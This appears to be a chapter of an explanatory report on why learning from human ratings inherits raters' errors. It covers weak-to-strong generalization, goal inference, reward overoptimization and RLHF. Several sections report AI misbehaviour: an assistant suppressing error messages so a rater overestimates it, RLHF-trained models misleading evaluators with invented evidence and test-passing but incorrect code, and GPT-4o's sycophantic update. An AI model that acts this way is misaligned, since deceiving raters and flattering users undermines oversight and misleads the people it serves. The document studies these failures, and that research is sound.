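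Suppose three demonstrations show a robot running 10, 20 and 30 meters in the same time, and someone ranks the longer runs higher. A policy trained to imitate these runs will cover 30 meters at best. A reward model that has learned to associate forward speed with a high rank will give a higher reward to a 40-meter run, although no demonstration contained one. But the ranking doesn't include the reason the third run was best. If the robot also leaned further forward in the faster runs, the reward model might reward leaning, and the policy could learn to make the robot fall forward.

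T-REX significantly outperformed its demonstrations on two of three simulated walking and running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, at every level of demonstration quality. The demonstrations came from partly trained programs and the rankings from the tasks' own scores, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of human mistakes in ranking.

Extrapolation also assumes that whatever made one example better than another will keep helping as it increases. Passengers may prefer a bus every 15 minutes to one every 20, and one every 20 to one every 30. We can reasonably infer that they would like a bus every 10 minutes even more, but a policy that extended this trend to a bus every 30 seconds would fill the street with empty buses.

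### Strong students with weak supervisors

It is hard to test directly how people would supervise a model that exceeds them at most tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study from OpenAI, replaced the people with a small language model. The researchers first trained the small model on correct labels, which made it the weak supervisor. It then labeled new examples, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels alone. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to measure the best result they could expect from it. They called this the ceiling, and summarized the outcome as:

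performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

The ceiling is the score the student would have reached with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling.

The students consistently outperformed their supervisors on language tasks. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, report that a GPT-4-level student recovered a substantial part of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor. On chess puzzles, students recovered little when the supervisor was much weaker. They did worst at reward modeling, which is discouraging for RLHF.

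The student in these experiments has already learned a great deal from its original training text. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) describes the 2023 study's explanation that the weak labels draw out this knowledge. On this view, a supervisor who can roughly indicate the task is good enough, because the student does not have to learn the task from the labels.

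The same point affects how to read the formula, because a student may be better than its supervisor before any training on the supervisor's labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, report results on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge that show how large this effect can be:

| | Accuracy | Gap recovered, measured from the supervisor | Gap recovered, measured from the untrained student |
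|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 43.1% | 0% | |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 81% | 0% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 74.7% | 83% | 12% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

The trained student recovered 83% of the gap when measured from the supervisor's score, but nearly all of that advantage existed before training began. The right-hand column, which uses Uzunoğlu and colleagues' measure, shows that the weak labels themselves provided about an eighth of the benefit of correct ones.

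### When a student copies its supervisor's mistakes

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 identifies conditions under which the student learns the supervisor's correct labels without also learning the wrong ones, even though its training rewards it for matching both.

One of these conditions concerns what the student is able to represent. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study linear students, which can only produce weighted sums of fixed features. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. For the simplest kind of linear student, the average squared errors are:

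supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = representable part + floor

The floor is the error that the student would make even with correct labels. The student outperforms its supervisor exactly when the unrepresentable part of the supervisor's error is larger than the floor. Suppose the supervisor's error is 10 points and the floor is 1. If 7 of those 10 points are unrepresentable, the student's error is 10 − 7 + 1 = 4. If only 0.5 points are, the student's error is 10.5, slightly higher than the supervisor's.

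Two equally accurate supervisors can produce students of very different accuracy. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervision with an average squared error of 5 leads to a student error of 3 in one case and 6 in another. A developer cannot always tell such cases apart by studying the labels. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs and the supervisors' labels are identical but the right answers differ. Training on one supervisor's labels lowers the error by 3 in the first situation and raises it by 1 in the second. The developer would need some correct labels to tell which situation they are in.

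A student that can represent all of its supervisor's errors may still avoid many of them if it learns them later than it learns the truth. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyze a very wide network that learns from a narrower one. The narrow network's output is a sum of many patterns, and after training for a time t the student has learned this share of each one:

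1 − e^(−ψt)

The number ψ measures how quickly the student learns a pattern, and is larger for simpler patterns. Suppose the correct pattern has a ψ of 1 and the supervisor's mistakes have a ψ of 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned more than 99% of the correct pattern and 5% of the mistakes. By t = 500, it has learned more than 99% of both.

If an assumption about large networks holds, stopping the student's training at the right time can reduce its error to roughly the square of the supervisor's. Oliveira and Paquette support this assumption with simulations but do not prove it. For example, a supervisor's error of 0.1, measured as a share of the total variation in the right answers, could become about 0.01 in the student. The improvement can be smaller when the right answers mix simple and complex patterns, because different patterns require different stopping times.

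Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, use a mathematical model of image recognition to show how a student can correct its supervisor's errors. For example, a dog's face may be easy to detect and its tail hard. A weak supervisor that recognizes only faces guesses at random when a picture shows just a tail. But many pictures show both, and the supervisor labels those correctly because of the face. A stronger student can learn from them that tails also indicate dogs, and then recognize dogs in the pictures the supervisor got wrong. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student's error can fall almost to zero early in training. When they continued training until the student matched every one of the supervisor's labels, its error rose again to nearly the supervisor's level.

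More labels can have the same effect as more training. Zeinalpour and Najafi analyze linear students trained to completion and find that such a student outperforms its supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels. With too few, it learns too little about the task, and with too many, it can reproduce the supervisor's noise. They cite a 2025 study of language models in which adding labels from a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage.

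Awano and Suzuki study reward models, where the 2023 results were weakest. In their analysis, the student starts with a rough estimate of which features matter for each task, and the weak supervisor's labels help refine it. The student needs fewer examples than the supervisor did, but its guaranteed accuracy still depends on the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor's labels point in slightly the wrong direction, that limits how precisely the student can find the right one.

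In these analyses, the best time to stop training and the best number of labels both depend on how the supervisor's labels differ from the truth, which a developer cannot measure without some correct answers.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead use a limited supply of correct answers to train a small network that predicts which of the supervisor's labels are right. The network takes as input the supervisor's internal activations, the numbers the supervisor computes on the way to its answer. The student then trains only on the labels that the network rates most likely to be right. For general knowledge and mathematics, the correct answers came from different question sets than the student's training data.

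This filtering raised the score of the student in the table above from 74.7% to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it achieved with correct labels. Across eight pairings of supervisors and students on general knowledge, training on the filtered labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two.

On chess puzzles, the weakest supervisor solved 6.9% of the test positions. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, solved 38.1% after training on that supervisor's unfiltered labels, 44.1% after training on the filtered ones, and 39.9% after training on the same number of correct labels. The filtered labels' advantage over the correct ones came mainly from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles and replaced the few labels that the dataset marked as wrong, the score fell only slightly, to 43.6%.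 When each student supervised the next larger one in a chain of training runs, the final student solved 48.2%.

The results were less consistent with another family of models, where the largest student solved 41.5% of the puzzles when trained on filtered labels and 54.5% when trained on correct ones. Filtering also worked less well when the new task had a different format, as when the researchers trained a filter on multiple-choice questions and applied it to chess.

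### Whether human errors are easier to copy

The supervisors in all the weak-to-strong experiments were models, and their mistakes may not resemble human ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* raises this objection. Large language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they can often predict what people would say, including what people would get wrong. They have much less training in predicting the mistakes of a particular small model. In Li and Cai's terms, more of a human supervisor's error might be representable, and a student might learn it early.

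The chess networks did learn from real players, whom they surpassed, and the summarization model did learn from real raters, but neither result fully answers the objection. The worry arises from a model's knowledge of human writing, and the chess networks started with none. Human raters also judged the summaries to be better, so any mistake the raters share would not have shown up.

Another reply is that developers can find and remove the errors, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues did with a filter that depends on the supervisor's internal activations. Developers can't read such activations in a human rater, so a filter for people would have to use other clues, such as the rater's response time, stated confidence, or accuracy on similar questions with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

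Li and Cai's results suggest that researchers could use correct labels for a sample of cases to test whether a student trained on a group of human supervisors improves on them. In Li and Cai's setting, the number of correct labels needed to decide how much weight to give each supervisor depends on the number of supervisors and the noise in the labels, not on the number of features the student has. That is encouraging where correct labels are expensive but obtainable. However, their proofs apply only to linear students, and getting a correct label for a transit plan could require building the line.

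### What each mechanism requires of the errors

| Mechanism | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Recognizing better work | Ratings must still tend to rise with quality among the outputs that the model produces |
| Averaging | Mistakes must be independent enough for the right answer to be the most popular one |
| Selecting knowledgeable sources | People who are wrong about a subject must write less about it than people who are right |
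| Extrapolating from a ranking | Mistakes in the ranking must not favor some other feature, and the trend must continue past the best example |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | The student must be unable to represent the mistakes, or must learn them later than the truth |

A prejudice against unfamiliar transit layouts, like the one that sank proposal D, could fail all of these tests. Raters would give the best plans low scores, and so would a larger panel. Professional planners might share the prejudice, in which case giving more weight to people who write about transit wouldn't help. A ranking would point toward ever more conventional layouts. A student model trained on existing plans could easily detect unfamiliar layouts, so it would probably learn the prejudice early.

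## Why human errors cannot simply be subtracted

A prejudice against unfamiliar transit layouts would do little harm if developers knew how large it was. Raters gave proposal D a 4 when its true value was 9, so adding 5 points to the rating of every unfamiliar layout would put D back in first place. To learn such corrections from how people judge and choose, a system would have to work out which of their judgments are mistakes, and a record of the judgments doesn't include that information.

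### A complete record of human choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer goals from behavior. The system observes what someone does and looks for a reward function (a rule that assigns a value to each outcome) that would explain it. A system that found the right reward function could pursue the person's goals more skillfully than the person does.

In 2015, Paul Christiano isolated the main difficulty in what he called the easy goal inference problem. Suppose a system has unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any possible series of observations. It must produce any reasonable account of roughly what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open, and real systems have far less computing power and information about human behavior.

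The table is not enough because it mixes the person's mistakes with their good decisions. Developers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the city's planners would propose A 70% of the time, just as they do. To do better than the planners, the system needs a model of human error to identify which of their choices to depart from. The chess networks that surpassed the players they learned from relied on a crude error model, in which lowering the temperature treats unpopular moves as blunders. Such moves often are blunders in amateur chess, but the same rule would discard proposal D.

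Most methods assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose better options more often and make mistakes at random. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the same assumption about raters. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) shows the weakness of this assumption with the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but a system that assumes random mistakes can't rule out that the student overestimated it and had hoped to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias could be worse. A system that wrongly assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasures may infer that they enjoy writing late at night, and delete the draft so they can write it again.

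Christiano thought that inferring goals could work for driving from one point to another, because people drive fairly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He doubted that it would work for designing a city, where the consequences of a decision extend beyond one simple domain. If a planner rejects a cheap rail route, the reason could be ignorance, a legal constraint, or a concern for a neighborhood that the system has not considered. Christiano expected describing how people depart from rationality to be about as hard as describing all of their behavior. He also doubted that people have a fixed set of goals to recover. The most principled answer to what the human brain optimizes may be reproductive success, which is not much help in designing a city.

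### One behavior, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone cannot reveal a person's goals. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a decision procedure p, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all of the person's biases. If π is the person's complete behavior, a pair fits when

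p(R) = π

The theorem states that for any behavior π and any reward function R, there is a decision procedure p that produces π from R. To prove this, let p be the procedure that produces π whatever R is. Observing behavior, however thoroughly, therefore does not rule out any reward function.

Consider a planner who always chooses the cheaper of two routes. Route 1 costs $400 million and would carry 20,000 passengers a day, while Route 2 costs $500 million and would carry 40,000. The planner chooses Route 1. At least four explanations fit this choice and every other choice the planner makes between routes:

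| Goal | Decision procedure | Route that best serves the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Picks the best option for the goal | Route 1 |
| High cost | Picks the worst option for the goal | Route 2 |
| Most passengers per dollar | Picks what seems best, but assumes all routes attract equal numbers | Route 2 |
| None | Picks the cheaper route regardless | Either |

Only the passengers-per-dollar explanation involves an ordinary mistake that a system could usefully correct. Asking the planner for reasons would not settle which explanation is right, because the answers are also behavior, and the system would have to assess whether they are accurate.

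The low-cost explanation has a counterpart for any behavior. If a goal gives 1 point for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, the person is a perfect reasoner with a very odd goal. The perverse explanation also generalizes. If a procedure p turns a goal R into behavior π, a procedure that reverses the sign of any goal before applying p turns −R into π.

The system cannot protect itself by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about regret, which is the value a system loses compared with the best it could have done. Whatever the system does, its regret under some goal is at least half of the largest regret possible. If there are two routes and no reason to favor either, tossing a coin gives exactly half the largest regret on average, and no other strategy can guarantee less.

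When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits can generate the person's behavior by applying p to R, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. The odd-goal, perverse and goalless explanations need only a few more lines than that program, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation also adds very little length, so simplicity can't be used to tell a goal from its opposite.

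Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation would be longer than these three because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to cover why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their claim about length is a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of a sensible explanation, which would probably solve the original problem. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character.

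People nevertheless infer each other's goals every day, and they often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. The theorem therefore allows goals to be inferred, as long as somebody supplies assumptions that cannot be learned from behavior.

Examining a decision-maker's internal workings might supply some of the missing information. In one example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win money and call because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and call because his confident manner suggests he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, someone who knew what the variables stood for could tell which is true by reading her code. With a human brain, researchers would first have to work out what the internal signals represent.

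### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also make mistakes because they see less than the system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while a rater reads a log of its work. The assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

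Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they were about what happened, but they are about what the rater believes happened. With enough comparisons, the score that it learns for a log o is, up to a constant:

learned score(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

Here s is a possible sequence of events, G(s) is its true value, and B(s | o) is the probability that the rater assigns to s after reading the log o.

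Suppose that skipping the installation is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −2, and a hidden failure −4. A rater who sees nothing in the log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant skipped the step. The silent log then scores 0.25 · (−4) + 0.75 · 0 = −1. This is higher than the −2 for a visible failure, so training favors hiding the error, although that is the worse outcome. If the rater thought a hidden failure was more than 50% likely, the silent log would score below −2 and training would no longer favor hiding the error.

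Lang and colleagues prove that, when the same events always produce the same observations, if RLHF favors a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the favored policy must have at least one of two faults compared with the optimal one. In "deceptive inflation", the policy looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. In "overjustification", the policy gives up some true value so that the rater underestimates it less. The paper compares overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

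The raters in this analysis are better than real ones in some respects. They know what they value and, apart from some random error, choose the option with the highest expected value given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues expect the problems with real people to be at least as bad.

Even if a developer knew exactly what raters believed and took it into account, that might not be enough to correct for their errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If a rater considers both cases equally likely and scores the log 5, each case could be worth 5, or the one with suppression could be worth 9 and the other 1. The developer can learn only the average from the ratings, so a system could still learn to suppress errors.

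Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small test cases with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one success to luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to determine the answer.

### Modeling what raters believe

Nobody can list a real rater's probability for every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modeling beliefs about a smaller number of features instead. It describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes gave it good ratings when it was only in front of the ball. Given a model of the raters' belief that the hand was holding the ball, the system could have learned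 that they valued grasping, despite their apparent approval of hovering.

Their method assumes that both ratings and true values are sums over features:

rating = Σ (believed amount of feature) · (value of feature)

true value = Σ (actual amount of feature) · (value of feature)

The system uses the ratings and the raters' beliefs about the features to calculate how much they value each feature, then applies those values to the actual features. Suppose a programmer rates a working piece of code 4 because they haven't noticed its security flaw. They rate an equivalent piece with the same flaw −2 because they do notice it. The system can infer that working code is worth 4 and the flaw −6, so the first piece should also have received −2.

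The second piece of code is essential because if the programmer had never noticed a security flaw, their ratings would contain no evidence of how they feel about flaws, and the system could even conclude that the programmer likes them. Raters can therefore misjudge some outputs, as long as they notice each kind of problem often enough to reveal how much it matters to them.

The system also needs to know the actual features and the believed ones. Lang and Forré suggest taking the actual features from the internal representations of a very capable model. For the raters' beliefs, they suggest asking the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. Their paper is theoretical and does not test whether either method would reproduce what people overlook.

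The system could use ratings of layouts that raters understand to learn how much they value ridership, and then apply that value to proposal D's actual ridership. But it would need an accurate forecast of how many people would ride D, so the method replaces the problem of biased ratings with a prediction problem.

### What a correction has to assume

In a narrow domain, developers can assume that people are roughly rational and make a particular kind of mistake. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured in *Human irrationality* how much it matters to assume the right kind. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and had a system infer their goals from their behavior. When the system treated these biases as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behavior.

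With the correct error model, however, a biased person could be more informative than a perfectly rational one. In one driving example, a rational driver takes the same path whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, while one who doesn't stays in lane, so the mistake reveals the preference. Knowing the type of bias and only its approximate strength still led to better inferences than treating the errors as random noise.

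Chan and colleagues used simulations because they could not check inferences about real people's goals. An experimenter could ask people what they want, but would have to assume how accurately they report it.

Another option is to give raters more time and more information about the likely consequences, let them correct their own mistakes, and then rely on their revised judgments. This requires no theory of human error, but it assumes that reflection improves judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people report about their own values, and that arguments can change people's minds about which choice is rational. Someone therefore has to decide which arguments and information the raters will receive. More reflection also can't supply facts that nobody has yet, such as how many people will ride a proposed transit line.

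Developers could also measure people's errors on cases where the right answer is known. Shah and colleagues tried a version of this with simulated people in small navigation tasks. They trained a system on tasks where the person's goal was given, so that it could learn how the person's choices departed from that goal and use this to infer goals in new tasks. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network that modeled the person's planning was imprecise, and this reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases increased it.

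Better networks since 2019 may have reduced that loss, but the method still depends on people making the same kinds of mistakes in the new tasks as in the known ones. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

The errors in American ridership forecasts changed from one group of projects to the next. Suppose a system had learned from the earliest group, which averaged 42% of its predicted ridership, to multiply every forecast by 0.42. This correction would have slightly improved the forecasts for the second group, where ridership averaged 67% of the forecast. A typical forecast would have been about 37% too low instead of 49% too high. But it would have made the forecasts worse for the third group, where ridership averaged 75% of the forecast. A typical forecast there would have been 44% too low instead of 33% too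 high.

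## What optimization does to a judge's mistakes

Even rare rating errors can do harm if developers cannot correct them, because training selects for highly rated outputs instead of sampling at random. An output can get a high rating either because it is good or because raters overrate it. Proposal D was a good plan that raters undervalued, but overrated plans become a bigger problem as the search widens, because a wider search is more likely to find them.

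### Choosing the best of a thousand proposals

Suppose a city receives 1,000 transit proposals whose true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raters score each one with an independent random error that has the same distribution. On average, the highest of the 1,000 ratings is about 4.6, but the proposal that receives it has a true value of only about 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula, which simplifies to this when values and errors both average zero:

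expected true value = rating · variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Here the two variances are equal, so half of any high rating is error. The raters are unbiased, since their errors average zero across all the proposals, but the winner is overrated because the city chose it for its high rating.

This effect could explain part of the shortfall in American transit ridership. If agencies tend to fund the projects with the highest forecasts, those projects will fall short of their forecasts on average, even if the forecasts for all the candidates are right on average.

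Searching is still worthwhile with errors of this kind. A proposal picked at random has an expected true value of 0, compared with about 1.1 for the top-rated of ten and about 2.3 for the top-rated of 1,000.

Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 proposals include beautiful drawings of the stations, which add 5 points to the rating and nothing to the true value. The winner almost always comes from those ten. Its expected rating rises to about 7.2, and its expected true value falls to about 1.1. The city would expect the same true value if it had looked at only ten ordinary proposals.

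Hiring more raters helps much less when such a feature is present. The table shows the winner's expected true value when the winner is chosen by one rater's score and when it is chosen by the average score of 100 raters whose random errors are independent.

| | One rater | Average of 100 raters |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading feature | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Ten proposals with the drawings | 1.1 | 1.5 |

A fixed bonus does limited damage, because once all the leading proposals have good drawings, the ratings again favor the better ones. If the city received 10,000 proposals and 100 of them had good drawings, the winner's expected true value would be about 1.8, compared with 2.7 if none had them.

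The size of the largest errors limits the harm. If no rating is wrong by more than e points, the top-rated proposal is at most 2e points worse than the best one, because raters can have overrated the winner by at most e and underrated the best by at most e. In the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant makes a similar point, arguing that a reward model can be slightly wrong as long as it is approximately right everywhere. The other participant recalls trying to read more pages per day and drifting toward lighter books. Page counts are a reasonable guide for comparing similar books, but a very poor one when the choice includes easy books that teach the reader little.

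### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the true value of a system's outputs changes as the system optimizes harder against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true value. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of this "gold" model's comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

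The researchers used two methods of optimization, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. In best-of-n sampling, the language model produces n outputs and the system keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The researchers measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 outputs gives a d of about 2.4.

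Relative to the starting model, the gold score R closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. α describes the early gains, and β describes how strongly further optimization reduces them. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the score peaks at d = 2.5, where it is 1.25 above its starting level, and returns to that level at d = 5. The reinforcement learning score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

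The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They tested the formulas in only one main setting. They also warn that the reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

Independent random error can't explain the falling part of the curves. In the 1,000-proposal example, such error reduced the benefit of searching but never made a wider search harmful. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization produces outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

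Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also improved the results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. This slightly eases the concern that stronger models will exploit a reward model more, but the researchers compared only two sizes and thought neither model could deliberately manipulate the reward model.

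The experiment also leaves out the raters' own mistakes, because it measures how far a reward model departs from the judge it learned from and treats that judge as right by definition. If the judge were a person who overrated beautiful drawings, the gold score would include that error and could keep rising after the true value had begun to fall.

### Extreme errors and limited data

Later work has extended these results to other training methods and other kinds of error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

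RLHF relies on its divergence penalty to limit the harm from a faulty reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

For example, if the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, errors above 1,000 points occur in one output in a billion. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, gains at least 1 point of average reward with a divergence of only about 0.013. A policy that instead produces errors above a million points one time in a million gains at least 1 point with a divergence of about 0.00003. Neither policy is noticeably better than the starting model in true value. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard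 deviation of 1, gaining a point of reward from errors alone would require a divergence of at least 0.5.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty improves the policy without limit. They found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. They therefore suspect that Gao and colleagues' curves fall because errors depend on true value.

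In one example from Kwa and colleagues, raters judge very good and very bad proposals perfectly but make large random errors about mediocre ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but their size depends on quality. Nearly all the proposals with extremely high ratings are mediocre ones that were greatly overrated, because truly excellent proposals are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true value of the top-rated proposals then falls to 0. I calculate that it approaches 1, the upper edge of the mediocre range, but in either case further searching stops helping.

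More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that in a simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no reliable improvement. In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. By that rule, this 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, although a plain logarithm sometimes fitted about as well. Neither the theory nor the experiments include a systematic error like the bonus for drawings.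 The reward model would learn such an error more precisely from extra comparisons.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

Experiments with a gold model can't show whether people would notice that an optimized output is bad. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. They didn't know which model had produced each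 output, and they earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained one reading model with a general reward model, built from users' choices between chatbot answers, and another with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings for the programming task, so they imitated the evaluators, who usually wrote two or three simple tests, by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

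| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

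After RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

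When Wen and colleagues instead trained on whether the output was actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the people whose judgments went into the task-specific reward model had no time limit. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the two-test reward was unusually easy to exploit. The study shows that RLHF can make errors harder to detect, but its figures are not estimates for current systems.

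### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

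The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. As quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users usually give a thumbs-up before acting on the advice, so the rating can't reflect how the advice turned out.

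OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but that users responded well to it in trials against the existing version. Those trials relied on much the same kind of judgment as the new reward, so they were likely to repeat its mistakes.

This explanation comes from the company that made the error, and it doesn't include a controlled experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward. Users complained about the flattery within days, which shows that people can catch this kind of failure quickly when it is conspicuous and the product has many users. They would have had more trouble noticing a subtle error in a technical report.

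### Why errors gather where reviewers miss them

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers how such errors could remain hidden when AI agents do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Under the plans it examines, the agents would help assess whether the next, more capable model is safe to use.

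Their argument concerns "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which they define as tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People easily recognize a picture of a bus, for instance, even though it is difficult to write down exactly what makes it one. It is harder to judge what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one, because experts may disagree and share the same blind spots.

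If developers train agents on human approval of their work, the agents learn to avoid the errors reviewers notice. The training does not discourage errors reviewers miss, and an error that makes a result look more convincing may even earn a higher rating. The remaining errors will therefore tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

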